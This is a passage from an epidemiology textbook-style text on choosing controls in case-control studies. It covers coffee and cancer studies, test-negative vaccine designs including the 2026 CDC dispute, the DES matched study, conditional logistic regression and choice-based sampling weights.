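The Swedish results suggest bias from hospital controls but do not clearly demonstrate it. Both relative risks use the same 99 cases, so the difference between them must come from the controls, and the hernia patients evidently reported drinking less coffee than people from the same parishes. However, the 90% intervals were wide (0.8 to 4.9 and 0.4 to 2.6), and the population controls answered by post and telephone, while the hernia patients filled in a questionnaire at diagnosis. In Baltimore, by contrast, the population controls gave the higher relative risks.

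If two control groups give different results, at least one misrepresents the source population or reports its exposure differently. Similar results are weaker evidence, because both groups can be biased in the same direction. MacMahon's team had compared their cases separately with cancer patients and with people who had other diseases. Both groups included many patients with digestive diseases, so comparing the two sets of results could not reveal the problem.

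### The second Boston study and the cohorts

In 1981 MacMahon planned a new study with a second control group from the general population and more detailed questions about coffee. Hsieh, MacMahon and colleagues (1986), in *Coffee and pancreatic cancer (chapter 2)*, reported on 172 new cases from Boston and Rhode Island, but the controls that IARC describes were again patients of the same doctors. Many had hernias, colitis or bowel obstruction. The association largely disappeared all the same:

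| Cups a day | Men, 1981 | Men, 1986 | Women, 1981 | Women, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1–2 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 or more | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Only the heaviest drinkers still had a raised risk, and it was of borderline statistical significance. The first study found an association at one or two cups a day and the second did not. Chance is a more likely reason for this difference than the controls' digestive illnesses, because both studies used much the same kind of controls.

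Cohort studies avoid the choice of controls altogether, and they record coffee drinking before anyone falls ill. IARC's *Drinking Coffee, Mate, and Very Hot Beverages* (2018) gave the most weight to a pooled analysis of such studies. It covered 14 cohorts with 853,894 people, of whom 2,185 developed pancreatic cancer. Other researchers have combined cohorts in different ways:

| Cohorts | Comparison | Relative risk (95% interval) |
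|---|---|---|
| 14, pooled | About four or more cups a day and none | 1.10 (0.81 to 1.48) |
| 4, never-smokers only | Two or more cups a day and none | 1.00 (0.86 to 1.17) |
| 20, to June 2015 | Highest and lowest intake in each cohort | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.86) |

The result for never-smokers in *Environmental Risk Factors of Pancreatic Cancer* is especially useful because smoking cannot confound it. The figure of 0.75, from *Coffee Consumption and Pancreatic Cancer Risk* (Ran, Wang and Sun, 2016), would mean that coffee protects against pancreatic cancer. It is weak evidence of protection, because the cohorts differed by more than chance would explain and the highest intake in one may be moderate in another. A 2026 review, *Coffee Consumption and Its Potential Implications for Digestive Tract Carcinogenesis*, cites mostly null results but also an estimate by Li and colleagues that each daily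 cup raises the risk by 5.87%. At five cups a day, that would be a relative risk of 1.33, about half of what MacMahon's team reported for three or more.

IARC now classifies the evidence as suggesting that coffee does not cause pancreatic cancer. It also revised its view of bladder cancer, for which its 1991 review had found limited evidence of harm, mainly from hospital-based case-control studies. The later reviewers noted that those studies often did not report which illnesses their controls had, and that these illnesses might have changed how much coffee the controls drank. The reviewers gave more weight to cohort studies and to studies with population controls, and found no consistent association between coffee and bladder cancer.

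## Vaccine studies that compare positive with negative tests

In the first Boston coffee study, many controls had illnesses that may have changed how much coffee they drank. Vaccine researchers also use sick people as controls, but they choose people whose illness looks the same as the cases'. In the *test-negative design*, everyone has sought care for the same symptoms, such as fever and a cough, and taken a test for the same virus. Those who test positive are the cases, and the controls are those who test negative, having caught something else.

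Researchers usually report the result as *vaccine effectiveness*, the percentage by which vaccination reduces the risk. *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, a review, gives the estimate as one minus the odds ratio, so an odds ratio of 0.5 means the vaccine is 50% effective.

The design became popular for influenza. The viruses change from year to year and manufacturers update the vaccine, so health departments need a new estimate of its effectiveness every season. *Theoretical Basis of the Test-Negative Study Design* (Sullivan, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cowling, 2016) describes how departments get this estimate using swabs that family doctors already take for routine surveillance. *The test-negative design for estimating influenza vaccine effectiveness* (Jackson and Nelson, 2013) had already called the design the preferred method for observational studies.

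### People who seek care

People who readily go to the doctor also tend to get vaccinated. In an invented population, 100,000 people seek care when they fall ill and 100,000 never do. Vaccination rates are 80% in the first group and 40% in the second. The vaccine lowers the risk of infection from 10% to 5%. Another illness with the same symptoms affects 10% of people, vaccinated or not, and nobody gets both.

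| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Odds of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-seekers who test positive | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Care-seekers who test negative | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| Whole population | 120,000 | 80,000 | 1.5 |

With test-negative controls, the odds ratio is 2/4, or 0.5, which is correct. With controls from the whole population, it is 2/1.5, or 1.33, so a vaccine that prevents half of all infections appears to raise the risk by a third.

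The population controls break the study-base principle because only care-seekers take the test, so half the population could never have become a case. The people who test negative are all care-seekers, and the other illness is equally common in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. These controls therefore work like a case-base sample, and the odds ratio equals the risk ratio even though a 10% risk is not rare. If the two illnesses occurred independently, and the researchers removed from the controls anyone who had also tested positive, the odds ratio would be slightly too low, at 0.47.

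*Test-Negative Design Reduces Confounding by Healthcare-Seeking Attitude in Case-Control Studies*, a commentary, shows the cancellation in general. Let Pᵥ be the share of sick vaccinated people who seek care and Pᵤ the share of sick unvaccinated people who do. Let S be the number of people with symptoms, with a second subscript i for the infection and n for other illnesses. Then

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P_vS_{vi}\,/\,P_uS_{ui}}{P_vS_{vn}\,/\,P_uS_{un}}=\frac{S_{vi}/S_{ui}}{S_{vn}/S_{un}}$$

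The shares cancel because each is the same for both illnesses. The commentary's justification is that patients do not know which illness they have until they take the test. That argument is weaker for Covid-19, since many people test themselves at home before deciding whether to see a doctor.

### The Delta variant in England

In spring 2021 the Delta variant of the Covid-19 virus was spreading in England, where Alpha had been dominant. Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2021) used the test-negative design to find out whether the Pfizer–BioNTech and AstraZeneca vaccines still worked against Delta. They linked England's vaccination register to its PCR test results up to 16 May, and included people aged 16 or over who had symptoms and took the test within ten days of falling ill, because it misses more infections after that.

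Sequencing identified the variant in some samples. For others, the team relied on a PCR test that targets three of the virus's genes. The test usually misses one of them, the spike gene, in Alpha but detects it in Delta. Among samples that laboratories had also sequenced, 95.3% of those with a detected spike gene were Delta and 99.6% of those without one were Alpha.

A person could contribute up to three negative tests. The team discarded negative tests taken in the three weeks before a positive test, or at any time after it, because they might have been false negatives. A first dose counted from 21 days after the injection, and a second dose from 14 days after.

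| | Controls | Alpha cases | Delta cases | Effectiveness against Alpha (95% interval) | Effectiveness against Delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated | 96,371 | 7,313 | 4,043 | | |
| One dose | 51,470 | 2,226 | 1,493 | 48.7% (45.5 to 51.7) | 30.7% (25.2 to 35.7) |
| Two doses | 23,993 | 143 | 340 | 87.5% (85.1 to 89.5) | 79.6% (76.7 to 82.1) |

These estimates come from a logistic regression that adjusts for calendar week, age, sex, region, ethnicity, deprivation, travel and several other characteristics. If effectiveness were calculated from the raw counts instead, two doses would appear to be 92% effective against Alpha but only 66% against Delta. Calendar time probably explains much of the difference. Among the sequenced cases, 85% of Delta infections but only 27% of Alpha infections came from the last three weeks, when more people had received a second dose. Kerr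 and colleagues showed that comparing people within the same week also affects which rate ratio the odds ratio estimates.

Two doses of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine were 93.7% effective against Alpha and 88.0% against Delta. Two doses of AstraZeneca's were 74.5% and 67.0% effective. The team also compared the variants without using any controls. If a vaccine works equally well against both, Delta should account for the same share of infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The results were broadly similar to those from the comparison with controls. England was then spacing doses up to 12 weeks apart, so the low effectiveness of one dose against Delta was an argument for giving vulnerable people their second.

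### Testing as a collider

Sullivan and colleagues used causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to look for bias in the design. *Test-Negative Designs with Multiple Testing Sources* describes a diagram with five variables. Arrows run from care-seeking to vaccination and to testing, and a chain of arrows runs from vaccination to infection to symptoms to testing.

Testing is a *collider*, a variable with two causes, here symptoms and care-seeking. Restricting a study to people with the same value of a collider can create an association between its causes, as happened with Berkson's hospital patients. Someone who avoids doctors but has taken the test is probably very ill. Among people who take the test, care-seeking can therefore become related to infection, and it is already related to vaccination. *Beware the Test-Negative Design* (Westreich and Hudgens, 2016), a commentary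 on Sullivan's paper, stresses this problem.

If care-seeking is all or nothing, as in the invented population, everyone in the study is a care-seeker and the association cannot arise. Suppose instead that the reluctant half of the population sometimes takes the test:

| When reluctant people take the test | Cases, vaccinated / unvaccinated | Controls, vaccinated / unvaccinated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
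| Never | 4,000 / 2,000 | 8,000 / 2,000 | 0.50 |
| For half of infections and half of other illnesses | 5,000 / 5,000 | 10,000 / 5,000 | 0.50 |
| For half of infections and a tenth of other illnesses | 5,000 / 5,000 | 8,400 / 2,600 | 0.31 |

The third row could describe an infection that usually makes people sicker than a cold does. Few people who are reluctant to seek care get tested when they have a cold, so the controls are mostly care-seekers and too many of them are vaccinated. The vaccine then looks 69% effective instead of 50%. Researchers can reduce this bias by studying only people with equally severe symptoms, such as patients admitted to a hospital.

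Differences in behaviour can also cause ordinary confounding. Care-seekers may avoid crowds, which halves their risk of the infection but does not change their risk of the other illness. If reluctant people get tested half the time they have either illness, the vaccine then looks 62.5% effective. If avoiding crowds protects equally against both illnesses, the estimate is again 50%.

Including people without symptoms causes a different problem, because they often take tests for reasons related to vaccination. If an employer makes unvaccinated staff take regular tests, and this adds 5,000 unvaccinated people with negative results to the original example, the odds ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.75. Lopez Bernal and colleagues avoided this problem by including only people with symptoms.

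Kuitunen, Uimonen and colleagues, in *COVID‐19 vaccination status and testing rates in Finland*, found that vaccinated people took far fewer tests, and concluded that a test-negative study there would have overstated the vaccine's effectiveness. By the commentary's algebra, however, a lower testing rate cancels out of the estimate unless vaccinated people skip more tests when they have Covid-19 than when they have something else. Kuitunen and colleagues recommend reporting testing rates, and consider the test-negative design most suitable for outcomes that do not depend on the patient's behaviour, such as admission to intensive care.

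### Effects on symptoms and on other illnesses

A vaccine may make an infection milder without preventing it. If it prevents no infections but halves the chance that an infected person develops symptoms, a test-negative study will estimate that it is 50% effective. This is its effectiveness against symptomatic illness, not infection, so researchers must specify which they mean. Lewnard, Tedijanto and Cowling (2018) worked out how the odds ratio relates to a vaccine's protection against infection and against illness once infected in *Measurement of Vaccine Direct Effects Under the Test-Negative Design*.

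Vaccination can also cause symptoms. A person with a fever the day after an injection may take a Covid-19 test, and a negative result adds a vaccinated control. For this reason, Lopez Bernal and colleagues left out the day of vaccination and the three days after it.

The controls must not owe their illness, or their escape from one, to the vaccine. If the vaccine changes the risk of other illnesses, the study estimates

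$$\text{OR}=\frac{\text{risk ratio for the infection}}{\text{risk ratio for the other illnesses}}$$

A vaccine that halves the risk of infection and also prevents 20% of the other illnesses has an odds ratio of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. It looks only 37.5% effective rather than 50%, because the extra benefit lowers the estimate. If vaccinated people caught 20% more of the other illnesses, that harm would raise the estimate to 58%.

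A second vaccine can have the same effect. Many people who get a Covid-19 vaccine also get a flu vaccine, and some controls in a Covid-19 study have influenza. Suppose the flu vaccine halves the risk of influenza, which causes half of the non-Covid illnesses among people without a flu vaccine. Suppose also that 75% of care-seekers with a Covid-19 vaccine have had the flu vaccine, compared with 25% of the rest. Too few of the controls are then vaccinated against Covid-19, and a vaccine that is 50% effective looks 42% effective. Excluding controls who test positive for influenza removes the error, as does adjusting for flu vaccination.

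### Errors in the test

A false negative puts an infected person among the controls, and a false positive puts someone with another illness among the cases. Both errors usually make a vaccine look less effective, but their size depends on how common the infection is:

| Estimated effectiveness when the true figure is 50% | Unvaccinated infection risk of 10% | Unvaccinated infection risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
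| Perfect test | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Test misses 20% of infections | 45.5% | 49.5% |
| Test is positive in 3% of other illnesses | 48.5% | 38.5% |

At the start or end of an epidemic, when most people with symptoms have something else, even a few false positives make up a large share of the cases. False negatives matter more at the peak. Test errors can also distort a comparison of two variants if the test detects one better than the other. Lopez Bernal and colleagues thought this might happen with a new variant, because doctors may detect more of its infections early, when people carry more virus.

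### Comparisons with randomized trials

Researchers can check the test-negative design against a placebo-controlled trial. They take the trial participants who fell ill and were tested, analyze them as a test-negative study, and compare the result with the trial's own estimate. De Serres and colleagues did this for influenza vaccines in 2013, and other researchers did it for rotavirus vaccines. The two methods gave similar estimates for both, according to *Protocol for a phase 3 trial to evaluate the effectiveness and safety*, which describes a test-negative study of an Ebola vaccine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The study's investigators did not consider a randomized trial feasible or ethical during the outbreak.

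Andrews, Halloran and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Test-Negative Design for COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness Using Randomized Trial Data*, repeated the comparison with five Covid-19 vaccine trials in 16 countries. They analyzed 12,157 people with symptoms, of whom 2,835 had Covid-19 by the trials' main definition. Across ten groups of participants, the concordance between the two sets of estimates was 0.86 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.96), where 1 is perfect agreement.

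Andrews and colleagues also checked whether the vaccines affected other illnesses. The median efficacy against illnesses other than Covid-19 was 7.7%, and in the middle half of the groups it ranged from 2.7% to 16.8%. Most of the confidence intervals included zero. An effect of 7.7% would make a vaccine that is 50% effective against Covid-19 look 46% effective, and one of 16.8% would make it look 40% effective.

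These comparisons are good evidence that the other illnesses provide suitable controls. They provide little evidence about how well the design handles care-seeking, the problem it is meant to solve, because a trial assigns the vaccine at random and participants do not know whether they received it. Andrews and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to settings without confounding or selection bias, and write that studies of vaccines in general use must deal with both.

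A *negative control* can test for bias in those studies. It is an exposure that cannot affect the outcome, or an outcome that the exposure cannot affect, so any association must come from bias or chance. In the example where reluctant people took the test for half of infections but a tenth of other illnesses, an inert vaccine would have an odds ratio of 0.62 and look 38% effective. Researchers have no inert vaccine, but they can check whether a vaccine against an unrelated disease appears to prevent Covid-19. The check is useful only if the people who take that vaccine behave like those who take the Covid-19 vaccine; otherwise, even a reassuring result can be misleading.

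### The dispute over using the design for policy

Test-negative studies influence which vaccines people are offered. Lewnard and colleagues discuss the example of the nasal-spray flu vaccine in the United States. In 2026 the test-negative design became a political issue there. *Interim estimated effectiveness of 2025-2026 COVID-19 vaccines in adults* used records from a network that included 253 emergency departments and urgent-care clinics. It estimated that the updated vaccine reduced Covid-19 visits to these sites by 50% and Covid-19 hospital admissions by 55%.

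The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) planned to publish the study in its weekly journal in March, but its acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, objected to the method. *JAMA Network Open* published the study in June. ABC News' *COVID-19 vaccine study that was blocked from CDC journal is published elsewhere* (2026) reports Bhattacharya's argument that the design relies too heavily on assumptions, and that earlier infections and differences in behaviour could skew the results. At a CDC forum, the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff objected to including people with different diseases and asked why researchers had not used longer-term studies.

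Defenders replied that the design accounts for differences in who seeks care, and that earlier infection matters little now that most Americans have had the virus. A rough calculation supports the second point. Suppose an earlier infection halves the risk of another. If 80% of unvaccinated people and 60% of vaccinated people have already been infected, a true odds ratio of 0.50 would be estimated as 0.58, which understates the vaccine's effect. If the shares are 95% and 90%, the estimate would be 0.52.

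The objection about behaviour is harder to answer because the trials could not test it. But an effectiveness of 55% corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.45. Even in the invented example where reluctant people were five times as likely to take the test for the infection as for another illness, a vaccine with no effect had an odds ratio of 0.62, which is still above 0.45. Such a large difference in testing is unlikely among people ill enough to be admitted to hospital. A smaller bias is quite possible, and would matter more for ranking two similar vaccines than for deciding whether a vaccine works.

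Biostatistician Natalie Dean wrote in a commentary published with the study that the design's limitations are well understood and that its practicality outweighs them. In The Spokesman-Review's *CDC’s chief blocked a covid vaccine study*, she says that discarding the design would leave the country "flying blind" on vaccines for influenza, Covid-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. Michelle Barron, who co-wrote the study, accused officials of blocking it because it conflicted with the health secretary's views on vaccines. A department spokeswoman did not address the accusation directly but said the CDC does not base scientific decisions on predetermined conclusions. Defenders of the design also complained that officials had proposed no realistic alternative for measuring how well a vaccine works during the current season.

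## A hormone drug and a rare cancer in daughters, and the matching of controls

Test-negative studies choose controls who have the same symptoms as the cases. Investigators can also *match* controls by choosing, for each case, one or more people who share a characteristic with that case, as Doll and Hill did with sex and age. In 1971 Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer published a matched study with only eight cases, and it changed how doctors treated pregnant women.

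In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a cheap synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. In the late 1960s, young women began arriving at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Before 1966 the hospital had never recorded a vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. Herbst recalls in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* that "none of us had heard of it in young people". According to the epidemiologist Clapp, the doctors asked the other patients about DES after one told her doctor that her mother had taken it.

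### Eight cases and 32 controls

*Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, a later account that shares the study's title, describes the design. The team took seven patients whom Herbst had already written about and one from elsewhere. For each patient, they found four women without the cancer who were born in the same hospital within five days of her. They then interviewed the mothers about drugs, bleeding in pregnancy, earlier miscarriages, smoking and X-rays.

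| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mother took DES | 7 | 0 |
| Mother did not | 1 | 32 |

The odds ratio is infinite because one cell is empty, but we can still calculate the strength of the evidence. In seven of the eight sets, exactly one of the five mothers had taken DES. If the drug were harmless, the chance that she was the case's mother would be one in five for each set, and (1/5)⁷, or 1 in 78,125, for all seven.

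This slightly overstates the evidence, because the test included the cases that had suggested the hypothesis. But even if the doctors had picked DES from a hundred candidate exposures, the chance of such a result for at least one of them would be at most about 1 in 780. Eight cases were enough because nearly all of them had been exposed and none of the controls had. Detecting a drug that raised the risk by half would have taken hundreds of cases.

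A cohort study would have been far larger. *Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989) gives the risk to an exposed daughter as about 1 in 1,000 by age 34, so investigators would have had to follow 8,000 exposed daughters to expect eight cases. Doctors at first feared a much higher risk. The 1971 study could not have shown that the risk was low, because its odds ratio was compatible with almost any absolute risk. Herbst and colleagues later took the low figure as a sign that DES needs some other factor to cause the cancer.

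Matching on hospital and birth date did not control for the reason DES was prescribed. Doctors gave it to women who had bled or miscarried, and both were more common among the cases' mothers. If these problems, rather than DES, had caused the cancer, control mothers with the same history should have taken DES about as often as the cases' mothers. Some control mothers had such a history, but none had taken DES. Faulty memory is an even less likely explanation. To account for the whole result, about 28 of the 32 control mothers would have had to take DES and then forget or fail to mention it.

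A second study soon confirmed the finding, and the US Food and Drug Administration banned DES in pregnancy the same year. Because every control was the same age as her case, the 1971 data could not show whether the cancer had become more common in the generation born when doctors were prescribing DES. White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, used registry data and found higher rates among women born from 1947 to 1971 than among women born earlier. This is weaker evidence about the drug because the registry comparison does not identify which women's mothers took it.

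### What matching does to the sample

It is natural to assume that matching on age removes confounding by age, as it would in a cohort study that matched exposed people to unexposed people. In a case-control study it does not. Take an invented population in which 20% of people are older, and older people have both a higher risk of the disease and more exposure to its cause. The true odds ratio is 4 in each age group. The investigators have 1,080 cases and can choose 1,080 controls either at random or matched on age group:

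| | Cases | Random controls | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, exposed | 180 | 96 | 60 |
| Younger, unexposed | 360 | 768 | 480 |
| Older, exposed | 480 | 144 | 360 |
| Older, unexposed | 60 | 72 | 180 |
| Odds ratio within each age group | | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Odds ratio ignoring age | | 5.5 | 2.5 |

With random controls, confounding raises the unadjusted odds ratio from 4 to 5.5. Matching on age lowers it to 2.5, which is proportionally further from 4. Half the cases are older, so half the matched controls are too, and 39% of the matched controls are exposed, compared with 22% of the population. The investigators have deliberately violated the study-base principle and must correct the resulting bias in the analysis, which they can do by comparing people within each age group.

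*Thrombosis after Travel*, a commentary on a study that used patients' partners as controls, describes the same bias. Partners tend to travel together, so the controls' travel habits are closer to those of the cases than the source population's are. The bias pulls the odds ratio towards 1. If exposure had no effect, cases and controls of the same age would be equally exposed, and the unadjusted odds ratio would be 1. Ignoring the matching in the analysis can therefore hide a real effect, but it will not create a false one if the matching is exact and there is no other bias.

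Researchers match controls to cases to improve precision, but the gain is often small. In the example, after adjustment for age, the variance is almost the same with random controls (0.0133) as with matched ones (0.0135). Matching helps more when random sampling would yield few controls who resemble the cases. If only 2.5% of the population were older, a random sample would contain 27 older controls for 540 older cases, and matching would reduce the variance by 17%.

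*A simulation study on matched case-control designs* also found no distinct gain in precision from matching on a confounder. In its simulations, matching alone removed much of the bias, whereas in the table it overcorrects. Removing almost all of the bias still required adjusting for the confounder.

### Conditional logistic regression

Age groups are large enough to compare people within them. The DES study's sets had five women each, and a pair has only two people. Suppose that each matched set i has its own intercept αᵢ, which absorbs everything its members share, so that a person with exposure x has odds of disease

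$$e^{\alpha_i+\beta x}$$

Sampling by outcome multiplies these odds by a constant, which changes αᵢ but not β. Now suppose we know that exactly one member of the set is a case. The probability that it is person j is the probability that j is a case and the others are not, divided by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for every member. Dividing top and bottom by the probability that nobody is a case leaves only odds:

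$$\frac{e^{\alpha_i+\beta x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_i+\beta x_k}}=\frac{e^{\beta x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta x_k}}$$

The intercept cancels, so it needs no estimate. *Conditional logistic regression* multiplies these probabilities over all the sets and finds the β that makes the product largest. The same expression applies to a nested study that matches controls to cases on time.

If θ is the odds ratio, each of the seven DES sets with an exposed mother contributes a factor of θ/(θ + 4) to the likelihood. The eighth set provides no information about θ because its factor is always 1/5. The likelihood keeps rising as θ grows, so the estimate is infinite. If θ were 5.8, the chance of seven exposed cases in seven sets would be 2.5%, so an exact 95% interval runs from 5.8 upwards.

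The model can include other predictors as long as they vary within matched sets. In the study of travel and thrombosis, most controls were the opposite sex to the case, who was their partner. The investigators could adjust for sex because some pairs had a male case and others had a female case.

For pairs and a yes-or-no exposure, the result is simple enough to work out by hand. When both people are exposed, or neither is, the pair contributes 1/2 and says nothing about θ. A pair in which only the case is exposed contributes θ/(1 + θ), and one in which only the control is exposed contributes 1/(1 + θ). If there are a pairs of the first kind and b of the second, the likelihood is proportional to

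$$\frac{\theta^{a}}{(1+\theta)^{a+b}}$$

which is largest at θ = a/b. Pairing the matched controls in the invented example at random within age groups should give these counts:

| | Control exposed | Control unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Case exposed | 340 | 320 |
| Case unexposed | 80 | 340 |

The ratio of *discordant* pairs is 320/80, or 4. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that this ratio can estimate an odds ratio, a risk ratio or a hazard ratio, depending on how the investigators drew the controls, just as in an unmatched study. Whichever measure it estimates must be the same at every level of the matching factors.

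### An intercept for every pair

If an analyst instead fits ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for every pair, the answer will be wrong, even though this seems to adjust thoroughly for the matching.

Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses each αᵢ so that the fitted probabilities in the pair add up to 1, the number of cases. In a discordant pair the two log-odds are αᵢ + β and αᵢ. Two probabilities add up to 1 only if their log-odds are equal and opposite, so αᵢ = −β/2. The exposed person then has fitted odds of e^{β/2}, or √θ, and the unexposed person has odds of 1/√θ. When the case is the exposed one, both people contribute the same factor, and the pair's likelihood is

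$$\left(\frac{\sqrt\theta}{1+\sqrt\theta}\right)^2$$

When the control is the exposed one, the pair's contribution is 1/(1 + √θ)². Both contributions are the conditional ones squared, with √θ in place of θ, so the maximum is at √θ = a/b and the estimated odds ratio is (a/b)².

| Analysis of the 1,080 pairs | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, ignoring age and pairing | 2.5 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
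| Ordinary regression with a term for age group | 4.0 | 3.2 to 5.0 |
| Conditional regression | 4.0 | 3.1 to 5.1 |
| Ordinary regression with an intercept for every pair | 16.0 | 11.3 to 22.6 |

More pairs would not help, because each new pair adds an intercept that has to be estimated from two people. The estimate is inconsistent and converges to 16. The error shrinks as the matched sets get larger. With four controls per case and a weak effect, the estimated log odds ratio is about 25% too large, so a true odds ratio of 1.5 would be estimated as 1.66.

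### Overmatching

*The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhoea and contact with animals in Kenya, defines *overmatching* as matching on something closely tied to exposure but not a strong risk factor for the disease. Almost everyone in a matched set then has the same exposure, so the study loses power. Epidemiologists also use the word for two other mistakes: matching on a consequence of the exposure, and matching that isn't worth the expense.

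Using partners as controls reduces precision when couples travel together. Suppose that travel has no effect on thrombosis and that 20% of people have recently travelled. Among 1,000 cases with unrelated controls, about 320 pairs would be discordant. If the controls were partners and four in five travellers had gone with their partners, only 80 pairs would be discordant, and the variance of the estimated log odds ratio would be four times as large. The right analysis removes the bias from this kind of matching but cannot recover the lost precision. In the DES study, matching on the mother's doctor could have had the same effect. If a doctor had given every patient the drug, all five mothers in a matched set would have been exposed, and the set would have contributed 1/5 to the conditional likelihood whatever the odds ratio.

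Matching on a consequence of exposure is worse, because it biases the estimate even in a matched analysis. The young women with cancer also tended to have adenosis, an abnormality of the vaginal tissue, and Herbst's team suspected that DES altered the tissue before birth. If DES made adenosis 40 times as common, and the cancer arose only from adenosis, with the same probability whether or not DES caused the adenosis, the drug would multiply the risk of cancer by 40. But controls matched on adenosis would be as likely as the cases to have exposed mothers, so the odds ratio would be 1. Ignoring the matching in the analysis would not help, since every control would still have adenosis.

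The third mistake is matching on factors that may have little to do with the cancer, which makes controls needlessly hard to find. At a hospital where 1,000 girls were born each year, about 30 would have birthdays within five days of a given case, plenty for four controls. Requiring a mother of similar age might leave six, and requiring the same smoking habit as well might leave three. The investigators would then have to search other hospitals, accept fewer controls or drop the case.

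The choice of matching factors deserves more caution than the choice of predictors, because correcting an overmatched sample usually requires finding new controls, while an analyst who adjusts for the wrong variable can refit the model without it.

### When ordinary regression is enough

*Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?* disputes many researchers' assumption that a matched design requires a matched analysis. It cites a review of 37 matched studies published in 2010, in which only 43% were judged to have used proper methods. But most of the 37 had matched only on age and sex, and ordinary regression that adjusts for those factors can be valid.

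In the invented pairs, any younger control could have been matched with any younger case, so the particular pairing carries no information. Conditional regression still compares each case only with its own matched control, and its variance is 15% larger than that of ordinary regression with a term for age group. Ordinary regression tended to be more precise in the simulation study too. It can also keep a control whose case has dropped out, whereas conditional regression has to discard that control.

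This depends on adjusting for age properly. If the investigators matched on year of birth, a model with two broad age groups leaves some of the bias, and a single slope for age may be misspecified. The comparison of the two methods for age-matched data adds that ordinary regression works when exposed and unexposed people have similar age distributions, and suggests that a gap of twenty years between them would be rare in practice.

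*Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to writing up such studies, bases the choice of analysis on what the members of a matched set share. When they share attributes that everyone has, such as age and sex, analysis by category is sufficient. Siblings, friends and neighbours share many unmeasured characteristics, so no list of predictors can replace the set, and the analyst should use conditional regression. The DES study is closer to the second case, because women born in the same hospital in the same week had mothers who were exposed to the same local prescribing habits. Ignoring the sets would have made the result look stronger than it was, because the calculated probability of getting it by chance would have been 1 in 2.3 million instead of 1 in 78,125.

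Matching is therefore most useful for a strong risk factor that is much rarer in the population than among the cases, or for shared circumstances that are hard to measure. For an ordinary confounder that is easy to record, investigators can usually draw controls at random and adjust for it, which also lets them study its effect.

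## Travel surveys, and weighting when the model is wrong

Epidemiologists usually analyze case-control data, matched or not, with logistic regression, and sampling by outcome does not distort its slopes. Economists who study how people travel also use probit and other models in which this sampling distorts the slopes.

Suppose a planner wants to know why 5% of a city's 100,000 commuters take the bus while the rest drive. If her interviewers question 1,000 commuters at home, they should find about 50 bus riders. For less money, they can question 500 riders on buses and 500 drivers in car parks. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, worked out how to fit a model to such data. They expected savings wherever people gather according to their choices, as shoppers, students and patients do.

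### The weighted likelihood

Ticket sales and traffic counts tell the planner that the population's share of bus riders, τ, is 0.05. The share in her sample, ȳ, is 0.5. Manski and Lerman multiply each person's term in the log-likelihood by the population share of that person's choice divided by its sample share:

$$\ln L_w=\frac{\tau}{\bar y}\sum_{\text{bus}}\ln\pi_i+\frac{1-\tau}{1-\bar y}\sum_{\text{car}}\ln(1-\pi_i)$$

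Each bus rider counts as 0.1 of a person and each driver as 1.9. The inverse-probability weights would be 10 and 190, which are 100 times as large, but multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the estimates.

To see why the weights work, consider the *score*, the rate at which a person's log-likelihood term changes as the parameters change. Maximum likelihood looks for the parameters at which the scores add up to zero. Let E₁ be the average score of all the city's bus riders and E₀ that of all its drivers. In a random sample, the expected score is τE₁ + (1 − τ)E₀. In the planner's sample it is ȳE₁ + (1 − ȳ)E₀, because she has changed the mix of riders and drivers but has drawn each group at random. The weights restore the original mix:

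$$\frac{\tau}{\bar y}\,\bar y\,E_1+\frac{1-\tau}{1-\bar y}\,(1-\bar y)\,E_0=\tau E_1+(1-\tau)E_0$$

The weighted estimates therefore converge to the same values as estimates from a random sample. The argument doesn't depend on the formula for π, so it holds for probit too, even if the formula is wrong. In the invented population of smokers, the probit slope was 0.88. The enriched sample gave 1.51 without weights and 0.88 with them.

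The argument requires random selection within each group. Interviewers on buses meet daily riders more often than people who ride once a week, and weights based on the total number of riders cannot correct for that. choicer's *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, a guide to a statistical software package, also warns that weighting does not solve the problems with using price as a predictor. For example, if a bus company raises fares on its busiest routes, the estimated effect of fares will still be misleading.

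### Standard errors

Suppose that 60% of the bus riders but only 40% of the drivers live near a bus stop:

| | Bus riders interviewed | Drivers interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Near a stop | 300 | 200 |
| Further away | 200 | 300 |

The odds ratio is 2.25 and the logistic slope is 0.81, with or without weights. The usual variance formula sums the reciprocals of the counts, which gives a standard error of 0.13. But ordinary logistic software treats weights as numbers of people. With weights of 0.1 and 1.9, it calculates a variance of 1/30 + 1/20 + 1/380 + 1/570, for a standard error of 0.30. With weights of 10 and 190, it reports 0.03. Both of these standard errors are wrong, and they differ even though the data are the same.

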